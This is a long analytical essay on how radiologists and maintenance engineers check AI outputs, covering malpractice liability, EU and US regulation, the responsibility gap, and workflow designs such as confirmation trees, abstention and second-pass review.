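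The parties in a malpractice case usually settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, but Tobia and colleagues point out that they negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* puts the average payment in recent radiology cases at about $344,000. If a jury would award that much, and the chance of losing rose from 56.3% to 72.9%, the expected cost of a trial would rise from about $194,000 to $251,000. An insurer might then offer more to settle, even if no jury ever heard about the flag.

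This gives the radiologist a reason to agree with the model. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests.

The earlier example of 10,000 scans that a radiologist reads as normal shows how one-sided the incentive is. The model flags 585 of them, and 90 of those contain a bleed. If she overrides every flag, she is right 495 times and wrong 90 times. A jury would see one of the 90 and probably not hear about the 495. If she accepts every flag, 495 patients get a report of a bleed they don't have, and some may go without a drug they need.

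Neither radiology experiment included a case in which a radiologist accepted a false flag and the patient was harmed. The chemotherapy results suggest that people might be lenient in such a case, because participants in 2020 gave the two highest ratings to physicians who had followed advice that turned out to be harmful. It is unclear whether this incentive already affects practice. Few of the radiologists that Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed trusted the AI when it contradicted them, though some felt legally vulnerable when they overrode it.

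### What the law asks of the worker and her employer

To win a negligence case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. US courts traditionally compared the doctor's conduct with what other doctors customarily do. Some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances.

Both tests depend on whether a competent colleague with the same scan, the same flag and the same knowledge of the tool might have acted as the radiologist did, not on whether she could understand the model. The result can change as practice changes. If most radiologists come to reread every flagged scan, failing to do so could become a breach. Tobia and colleagues predict that the legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as its use becomes more common.

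A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of the people it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it never tests a tool on its own patients or doesn't train its staff to use it. In the engineer's case, if the pump fails and nobody is hurt, her employer bears most of the loss. It is unlikely to sue her, but it may discipline or dismiss her.

Manufacturers have often been harder to hold liable. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, US courts generally accept that the maker of a prescription drug or device has met its duty to warn patients if it adequately warned their doctors. Courts could apply the same reasoning to an AI tool that comes with instructions for the radiologist to read every scan herself. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article, found that courts in the UK and Ireland were reluctant to hold developers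 liable.

That may change in the UK. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. Their makers would be liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. The consultation runs until January 2027, so the law has not changed yet.

### The manufacturer's share in the EU

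The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies product liability rules to software by counting it as a product. It covers products first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, though ten other countries had published drafts.

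A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, because a hospital can expect about five misses for every 100 bleeds, based on NeuroICH's published test results. The manufacturer would also point out that clinicians are not supposed to rely on the tool for a diagnosis. A patient would have a stronger case if the tool found far fewer bleeds in practice than the manufacturer claimed, or if a software update had made it worse.

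The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but two rules help her when the model is opaque. First, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court may protect trade secrets and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective.

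Second, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Disclosure won't reveal why an opaque model missed this bleed, but it can produce test results and records of earlier failures, which may be more useful in court.

The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the radiologist was also careless. It may later recover part of the money from her or the hospital, if national law allows. A contract can't remove the patient's right to compensation either.

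A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it develops a model for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's model without the maker's approval and then puts it into service. Fine-tuning a bleed detector on local scans could therefore make a hospital liable for defects as well as negligence, if the change is large enough.

The directive covers people's injuries but not damage to property used only for professional purposes. If a missed fault makes the pump burst and injures a mechanic, he may have a claim against the software's manufacturer. The plant has no claim under the directive for its ruined pump or lost production, and would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on national law.

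The directive also leaves negligence claims against doctors and hospitals to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, but according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), it formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

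### The duty to oversee

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates how companies build and use these systems but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

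A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The Act will cover systems on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore go on for years using a bleed detector released in 2027 without these duties applying.

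The duties for medical tools are also not yet final. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because medical-device law already gives equal protection.

The Act may do little for the engineer. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 to exempt machinery from the Act's direct requirements and let the Commission add AI rules to machinery law instead. The amendment also limits "safety components" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. A pump alarm that a plant uses only to avoid stoppages would probably not qualify.

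Even where the oversight duties apply, they don't limit how many outputs one person may have to check in an hour. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan also suggests that knowing about automation bias is weak protection against it.

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from being classed as a medical device, on the condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (last revised in January 2026), recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language. It doesn't extend the exemption to tools for urgent decisions, because clinicians may not have time to review the basis. Under the revision, FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because a tool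 offers a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate.

The exemption never covers software that analyses medical images, so a bleed detector is a device no matter how well the radiologist understands it. A model that predicts illness from a patient's records could qualify if the clinician can review the basis for its predictions. FDA would then rely on the clinician to check them. That makes sense if she actually reviews the basis, but the experiments on explanations show that people can see the reasons for a wrong answer and still accept it. The guidance doesn't cover who has to compensate an injured patient.

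Human oversight can weaken a patient's position. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that EU data-protection law gives people safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing. If a radiologist formally makes the decision, those safeguards may not apply, even if she deferred to the model. Ankolekar also expects the AI Act to help patients get explanations, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage but not diagnostic devices in general.

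### Is anyone responsible for an error nobody could foresee?

Legal liability doesn't settle who deserves blame. Philosophers have usually held that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody who meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. We normally hold an operator responsible for a machine because she can predict how it will behave and decide whether to use it that way. If it behaves unexpectedly even though she followed the instructions, we hold the manufacturer responsible. But a machine that learns acts on rules that nobody wrote and that may change while it operates, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that we must either give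 up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

Matthias's argument is weaker for the models discussed here than for the machines he had in mind. Many medical models don't change between updates, so a manufacturer can test the version that hospitals will use. The manufacturer can't predict which bleeds the model will miss, but it can estimate how many. A brewery that knows one bottle in 10,000 will burst can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one. Similarly, the manufacturer and the hospital can be responsible for accepting a known error rate, and for whether they did enough to reduce it.

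A narrower gap remains. Suppose the model has been well tested, the hospital has good reason to use it, and the radiologist examines the scan carefully, but a faint bleed still goes unnoticed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. People also made blameless mistakes before AI, and society can still compensate the patient. The new danger is that a wrong output can change what a careful person sees. The British mammography experiment suggests that this can happen even when readers look at the right spot. A reader who can't notice this influence has less control over her judgement than people would assume from her signature.

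The engineer often has even less control. She can test a bearing for damage today, but she can't directly check a forecast that it will last three more months. If she postpones replacing it because of the forecast and it fails next week, it would be fair to blame her if she ignored warning signs, but not simply because the forecast was wrong.

### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

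One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made it worse. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were not ready for it. Elish argues that in both cases, public accounts put too much weight on the operators' errors and too little on the system that had made those errors likely.

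A few well-chosen accidents can show that this happens, but not how often. The mock-juror experiments fit her account only in part. When the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed, half of the participants found against the radiologist. That was no more than without AI, so the radiologist does not seem to have absorbed extra blame for the tool's failure. Participants did blame the radiologist more when the AI had caught the bleed. They judged only the radiologist, so the experiments can't show whether blaming the radiologist made people blame the hospital or vendor less.

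Product documents could still put a radiologist in a crumple zone. If a vendor writes in a tool's instructions that she is ultimately responsible for reviewing the images, it can sell the tool as a help to busy departments and then, after an error, argue that she shouldn't have relied on it. The EU directive limits the vendor's use of this defence against patients' claims, but it doesn't protect the radiologist's reputation or job.

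### Responsibility that comes with the job

One reply is that professionals take on responsibility for things they don't fully control. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this *role responsibility*. A ship's captain answers for the safety of the ship, although he didn't build it and doesn't always steer it. A senior surgeon answers for a trainee's work, even though the surgeon can't see into the trainee's mind either.

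In an article on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest that a person in a suitable position can accept responsibility in advance for what a machine does, even if she can't predict it. This would close Matthias's gap by agreement. A patient would know who has to answer questions, correct the record and help put things right. The worker who accepts this responsibility gets pay, status and authority in return.

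A ship's captain can refuse to sail, and a surgeon supervising a trainee can take over, but a radiologist may not be able to switch off the AI tool, reject the version her hospital bought or spend longer on each scan. If she would lose her job by refusing, she has hardly accepted the risk freely. It is still reasonable to expect her to explain her decision, however little she could control, but whether it is fair to punish her for the result depends on how much control she had.

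### The people who choose the tool and set the pace

A second reply is that whoever chose the model and set how much time people get to check it should bear more of the responsibility. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 60 scans a shift for 250 shifts a year, or 15,000 scans. The model misses two bleeds per 1,000 scans, or 30 a year. Careful checks catch 80% of these and quick looks catch 40%. A careful check takes two minutes longer than a quick look, so checking every scan carefully adds two hours to each shift.

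| Extra time per shift | Scans checked carefully | Bleeds that she and the model both miss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 60 of 60 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 15 of 60 | 15 |
| None | 0 of 60 | 18 |

A hospital that allows only 30 minutes can expect nine more missed bleeds a year than one that allows two hours. It could work this out in advance from its own records and change the schedule. The radiologist can choose which 15 scans to examine carefully, but she can't know which of the others contains a bleed. If one of the nine patients sues, the case will be about why she missed that bleed, although the schedule made several such misses almost certain. The hospital is at least as responsible as she is by the test of knowledge and control.

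A radiologist who never opens the scan is still responsible, and so is an engineer who ignores the smell of a burning bearing. The hospital can't control how carefully the radiologist looks in the time she has, and she might look less carefully if she weren't accountable at all. The hospital may still have been right to save the two hours, because the time might help other patients more, but the hospital should have to defend that choice, not the radiologist.

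A fair system would hold each party responsible for what it could find out and change. The worker would answer for how she handled the case in the time she had, the employer for the choice of model, the training and the schedule, and the manufacturer for the product's defects and the accuracy of its published error rates. But when responsibility is split among many people, it can happen that none of them is held responsible, and a patient may not be able to afford to sue three parties. An EU rule helps with this, but only when the product is defective. The manufacturer then owes the patient full compensation, even if someone else was also careless.

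We don't know whether jurors would divide blame this way. The radiologist is the only defendant in the published accounts of the mock trials, which don't mention her caseload that day. An experiment could vary the number of scans she had to read and let participants divide the blame among her, the hospital and the vendor.

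## Which ways of arranging the check catch errors at a bearable cost?

The employer who picks the model and sets the schedule also decides when the worker sees the model's output, whether a colleague reviews the case too, and which cases a person examines at all. These arrangements catch different errors, and those that require the least time and effort tend to miss errors that the worker and the model both make.

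### Judging before seeing the output

A hospital can require the radiologist to read the scan and record her answer before the model's result appears, as the radiologists at Urbanside did. This keeps the model's marks, or the absence of a mark, from influencing her first judgement.

Experiments on timing, such as *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, compare physicians who get AI advice after a first diagnosis with physicians who get it together with the patient's details. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI's suggestion came first, both the public and physicians did worse on the cases the AI got wrong.

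But people who have already formed an opinion are hard to correct. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten data sets in which people judged things such as skin lesions, colonoscopy images, faked videos and hotel reviews. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was at first wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13, the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their answer 80% of the time. So per 100 cases, the advice corrected about seven errors, introduced two or three, and left about 14 that it could have corrected.

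*The Devil's Advocate* argues that advice is more threatening when it arrives late, because the expert has to compare it with a judgement she has already made. Senior experts may mind this most, since their standing depends on deciding for themselves.

Judging first adds little time if the radiologist reads every scan anyway. If she takes five seconds to record each answer, 1,000 scans take an extra 83 minutes, plus the time to reopen those on which she and the model disagree. Judging first may also help her in court, since mock jurors found against a radiologist less often when she had done a first reading before seeing the model's flag.

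A detector that moves a suspicious head scan up the queue, or sends an alert to a phone, reveals its answer before anyone has read the scan. The hospital can't delay flagged scans to keep the radiologist's judgement independent, because the patients need a quick reading. But it could mix them with scans that are urgent for other reasons, so that the radiologist can infer less from a scan's place in the queue.

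### Prompts that force reflection

An employer can also make it harder to accept an output without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or decide before seeing it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as finding that people often deferred to the AI, even when it was wrong, unless the interface forced them to think. Participants liked the most effective designs least.

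The later trial of nudges for physicians supports a milder approach. But the group that did better had seen how accurate each answer was likely to be, so the trial doesn't show that a pause alone would help.

The formula for when a check is worthwhile suggests that a pause could work by reducing the extra time a check takes. Suppose the software keeps each flagged scan open for one minute, whatever the radiologist does. A two-minute check then takes her only one minute longer than accepting the flag at once, and the smallest loss that justifies checking falls from 3.4 minutes to 1.7. The drawback is 67 minutes of compulsory waiting per 1,000 scans, including on flags she could have settled in seconds.

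The same pause on the 933 unflagged scans would take more than 15 hours. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend the kind of prompt that would remind her that she and the model could both be wrong. Even at ten seconds each, these reminders would take 156 minutes across all 933 scans, and she would probably soon dismiss them without reading them. Showing the reminder on one unflagged scan in 20 would take about eight minutes. The hospital could choose those scans by risk, for example scans of patients who take blood thinners, but the rest would have no reminder.

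### Two independent judgements and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues propose a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a procedure in which nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority decides. This resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule for when to call in another doctor.

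For a yes-or-no question, let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI. If their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

Say people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. Both the first person and the AI are right in 68% of cases, only the person in 12%, and only the AI in 17%. When they disagree, a second person sides with whichever is right 80% of the time, which adds 9.6 and 13.6 points and brings accuracy to 91.2%. They disagree in 29% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.29 human judgements per case. Replacing the AI with a third person of the same ability as the other two would give 89.6% accuracy and take 2.32 human judgements.

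These figures assume that people and the AI make errors independently, but real cases differ in difficulty. In a hypothetical variation, 80% of cases are easy, and people get 90% of them right and the AI 95%. The other 20% are hard, and people get 40% of them right and the AI 45%. Overall accuracy is still 80% for people and 85% for the AI, but their errors now tend to fall on the same cases.

| | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in hard cases |
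|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | 68% | 72% |
| They disagree | 29% | 21% |
| Both wrong, so nobody looks again | 3% | 7% |
| Accuracy of the tree | 91.2% | 86.0% |
| Human judgements per case | 1.29 | 1.21 |

The gain over the AI alone shrinks from 6.2 points to one. More errors get through because the first person and the AI agree on the wrong answer, and the second person correctly settles only two-thirds of the disagreements, down from four-fifths, because many are hard cases. The tree also costs less to run now, so a hospital that tracked only its costs might think it was working better.

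Even with independent errors, the tree can do worse than the AI alone, because two people can outvote the AI when it is right. Subtracting *a* from the formula shows that the tree is better only if (h/(1 − h))² is greater than a/(1 − a). The tree is therefore better until the AI's accuracy reaches about 94% if people are right 80% of the time, or about 84% if they are right 70% of the time. As models improve, accuracy becomes a weaker argument for this arrangement, though a hospital may still want a person to answer for each decision.

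The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Where the AI also gave explanations, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

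Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining judgements that people had made separately, so nobody followed the tree when making them. In the melanoma experiment with 109 clinicians, one of the ten data sets, the gain was 3 points.

The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice directly. Across the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the wrong advice directly rejected it 80% of the time. A hospital that mainly fears the model's mistakes would therefore benefit less from the tree than the average suggests. The tree's benefit is especially doubtful for a bleed detector, because most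 of the detector's flags are wrong.

People did better in the tree than with AI advice when the second person, who breaks ties, had average or high ability, but slightly worse when that person had low ability. Since the tie-breaker sees only disagreements, a hospital could give the job to a senior radiologist without taking up her whole day.

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tried something similar with real patients in breast screening, using the AI as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading, and that any mammogram it scored above a threshold went to a joint discussion. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to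 1.09). The discussion was not a blind vote, however, and the radiologists recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged, so some of the benefit may have been lost at that stage.

### Models that decline to answer

A model can *abstain*, or give no answer, when it is unsure. This is meant to remove the outputs most likely to be wrong, so the worker has fewer bad ones to check.

Suppose the bleed detector gives no answer on the 100 scans that are hardest for it. In this invented example, those scans contain four of the 20 bleeds and a large share of the detector's errors.

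| | Always answers | Declines on 100 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 67 | 35 |
| False flags | 49 (73%) | 20 (57%) |
| Unflagged scans | 933 | 865 |
| Missed bleeds among them | 2 | 1 |
| Scans with no answer | 0 | 100, four with a bleed |

The radiologist has half as many flags to check, and more of them are right. But she gets no help with the 100 difficult scans, and 4% of these contain a bleed, twice the usual share. The screen must make "no answer" look different from "no flag", because a radiologist who confused the two would be less careful with the scans that need the most attention. Abstention also doesn't prevent the errors that the model makes with high confidence.

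Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to a model that sometimes declines to give advice. In their online experiment, 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a way to repay debt. One group got AI advice on every decision, while the other got none on two of the middle decisions. The researchers compared how often each group took the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

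The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 who rated their financial skill highest, acceptance was 38% when the AI always advised and 53% when it sometimes declined. Those whose AI sometimes declined also rated their mental burden lower, at 2.14 instead of 2.64 on a five-point scale. Everyone else reported the same burden in both groups, and their acceptance was 73% when the AI always advised and 68% when it sometimes declined, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted.

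Self-rated experts who got advice every time accepted less of it as the experiment went on. Abstention seems to have prevented this decline, which could matter for radiologists who get an AI opinion on every easy case. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the lower burden, but their analysis links only about 2 of the 15 percentage points to the lower burden.

The comparison may also make abstention look better than it is. Where one group got the two abstentions, the other got a recommendation for an equally good alternative, even if their first choice was already sound, so people may have been reacting to pointless advice. Because the AI's advice was always right and it abstained at random, the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors.

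### The model as a second pass

A worker can also finish the task alone and then use the model to look for anything she missed. Kraft and colleagues tested this with eight professional sleep scorers, who mark arousals in overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals. Arousals are brief disturbances that help to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. The scorers had help from an AI either from the start or in a second pass. The AI either showed only its suggestions or added explanations, including its confidence and the signals that had influenced it.

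Whether the second pass helped depends on which marks count as correct. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of real arousals a scorer finds with the share of the scorer's marks that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The average score rose from 0.42 to 0.56 when measured against the clinic's own marks, the kind the AI had learned from, but stayed at 0.57 when measured against a consensus drawn from the participants' unaided marks and the clinic's.

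The eight participants found on average 51 of the 76 arousals in the consensus standard when working alone, and 64 after the second pass. But their false marks rose from 56 to 91, so they added nearly three false marks for each extra arousal they found. They accepted many of the AI's suggestions but seldom removed their own marks. Only one of the eight removed any when working with the unexplained AI.

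The scorers may therefore have become more accurate, or they may only have moved closer to the habits of the clinic that supplied the training data. Any hospital that tests a tool against the labels used to train it faces the same ambiguity. The consensus is also an imperfect standard, since the scorers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

Kraft and colleagues also report that in the second pass, scorers did about 30% better with explanations than without them, relative to the AI's own score on the same recording. The raw scores were 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a difference of about 13%, and the AI had done worse on the recording that came with explanations. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recording.

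Using the AI as a second pass took longer than having its help from the start, and using the explanations also added time. Most participants preferred help from the start, but it can lead a scorer to skip parts of the recording. One scorer who had the unexplained AI from the start looked only at the places it had marked. A second pass prevents this because the scorer searches the whole recording before seeing the AI's marks.

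For the radiologist, a second pass differs little from judging first, because she makes a single decision about each scan. A second pass is more useful for long tasks with many possible findings, and it is best at catching omissions. If false findings are the main problem, the hospital would need a separate step in which someone reviews what the worker has already marked.

### Dividing the cases

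The remaining option is to give people and AI separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports a proposal by physician Eric Topol and AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar. The AI could gather the patient's background from the records before the radiologist interprets the images, or write the report after the radiologist makes the diagnosis. The hospital could also divide the cases, leaving some to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both.

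Topol and Rajpurkar argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and that clear roles would end this uncertainty. They give no trial data and call for pilot programmes. Clear roles would not remove all the checking. A summary of the patient's records could leave out the fall that explains a bleed, and the radiologist would find this out only by reading the records. Letting the AI clear normal scans by itself does remove the check, but then no person would be able to catch what the AI missed.

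The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a more cautious division of work. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. In the trial, an AI gave each examination a risk score, and those with low and intermediate scores went to one radiologist while those with high scores went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to one radiologist. That implies an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, or 45% fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a similar reduction in workload, 44%.

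*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. It compares the rates of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (93 cases).

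The difference could easily be chance, although Lund University's announcement calls it "fewer missed cancer cases". The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did.

There is better evidence that screening with AI found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so higher sensitivity doesn't always mean a better outcome. Sensitivity rose for invasive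 cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring.

These results are the best evidence that a hospital can reduce human reading without finding fewer cancers. But the trial tested risk scores and marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The 44% figure measures the amount of reading, not the strain. A radiologist who reads most mammograms without a colleague may feel more exposed, even if she reads fewer.

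MASAI saved reading time by dropping second readings, which a hospital where one radiologist reads each head scan cannot do. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, is closer to that situation because only one radiologist read each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support raised detection there from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. To save reading time, the hospital would have to leave some scans with no human reader, which MASAI never did.

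### What the employer has to supply

All of these arrangements depend on error rates, and published rates may not apply locally. Rates can vary widely even within one clinic. In the sleep study, the share of the AI's marks that were right ranged from 36% to 77% across patients' recordings.

A hospital should therefore test a bleed detector on its own scans before relying on it. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, it needs roughly 140 scans with a bleed. At 20 bleeds per 1,000 scans, collecting these from new patients would take about 7,000 scans, so the hospital would do better to use old scans with confirmed bleeds. Specificity is easier to measure, because with 500 bleed-free scans the hospital can estimate a rate of 95% to within about 2 points. Those scans should be an ordinary mix, including some of patients with calcium deposits or metal clips.

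The radiologist also needs to learn who turned out to be right in her earlier disagreements with the model. If later scans show that most of the false flags she saw involved calcium, she can better judge how much weight to give the next flag of that kind. Reviewing only disagreements would miss the errors she and the model share, so the hospital also has to review some of the scans on which they agreed. At the rates in the thousand-scan example, a random sample of 200 unflagged scans would probably contain no missed bleeds. Following up patients who return with worse symptoms would find more of them.

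An update can make this experience misleading. Suppose a new version of the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. In the thousand-scan example, it misses one bleed instead of two, but it raises 117 flags instead of 67, and 84% of them are wrong instead of 73%. A radiologist who doesn't know about the change might think her patients had changed, or start dismissing flags too quickly. The hospital should rerun its collection of old scans through the new version before anyone uses it, and tell the radiologists what changed.

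Finally, the schedule has to include time for the checks. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a shift sees about four flags, so checking each one carefully for two minutes takes eight minutes, compared with two hours for checking every scan. If the hospital adopts a tie-breaker, it must also give the second reader time to do it, or disagreements will wait in a queue while patients need treatment.

### What carries over to maintenance

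The evidence on second passes and on dividing cases comes from medicine. The data for the confirmation tree also include reviews, videos and predictions of rearrest, and the abstention experiment was about personal finance. None of these studies took place in a plant or workshop, so their numbers don't apply to the engineer, though some of the arrangements still seem practical for her.

| Arrangement | How a plant could use it | Main difficulty |
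|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Show which pump needs attention, but hide the model's diagnosis until the engineer records her own | The alarm itself still influences her |
| Forced reflection | Ask for one independent reading before a costly replacement | Staff may fill in the form without taking the reading |
| Confirmation tree | Ask a second engineer only when the first disagrees with the model | Both may rely on the same faulty sensor |
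| Abstention | Give no forecast when load or speed is outside the range in the training data | Someone must then monitor the pump another way |
| Second pass | Let the planner draft the week's jobs, then compare them with the model's list | The planner may add jobs but rarely remove any |
| Dividing cases | Leave spare or cheap pumps to the model and keep inspecting the critical ones | Savings come only from inspections the plant actually drops |

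Judging a case before seeing the model's answer works less well for alarms than for diagnoses. An engineer responsible for 500 pumps can't check them all herself first, and she bought the system partly to avoid that. But after an alarm, she can still decide what is wrong with the pump before reading the model's diagnosis.

The tree works well for questions that an engineer can answer well without the model, such as whether a vibration spectrum shows damage to a bearing's outer ring. It works poorly for forecasts of remaining life. If engineers are only slightly better than chance at predicting whether a bearing will last three months, two of them will often outvote a model that is right.

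Having a second engineer look at the same screen helps less than getting a different kind of evidence. Suppose one pump in 20 has a loose sensor that reports false vibration. The false readings will mislead the model and anyone who relies on the same data, however many people review it. A handheld meter or an oil sample doesn't depend on that sensor, so a plant that can make only one extra check should usually send someone to the pump.

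## What justifies relying on a model one cannot inspect, and what record shows it?

An engineer who finds signs of bearing damage with her own vibration meter can justify replacing the part without citing the model. But she can't measure next month's wear, and a radiologist with a stroke patient waiting may not have time to determine what a faint patch on a scan is. When a worker follows an output she couldn't verify, her main justification is that the model is usually right. Philosophers disagree about how strong that justification is.

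### A good track record

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this view to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, arguing that physicians can be justified in believing an opaque model's result if they have good evidence that the model is reliable. Such evidence can come from tests against known answers, checks that the results aren't an artefact of how the developers built the model, the model's successes and failures in use, and expert judgement.

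Medicine has long relied on evidence like this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have also sometimes made mistakes for reasons that seemed convincing. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of how the disease spread implied that this would prevent a relapse. Trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after less drastic operations.

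Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem, because a second program that explains the model is itself opaque. This is a fair objection to heat maps, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly.

*Beyond transparency* (2025), a later statement of the theory, defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. The bleed detector in the thousand-scan example is right on 949 of 1,000 scans, so it seems reliable, but only 18 of its 67 flags are right. By the theory's own standard, a radiologist has good reason to believe that an unflagged scan is clear, but not to report a bleed merely because the model flagged one.

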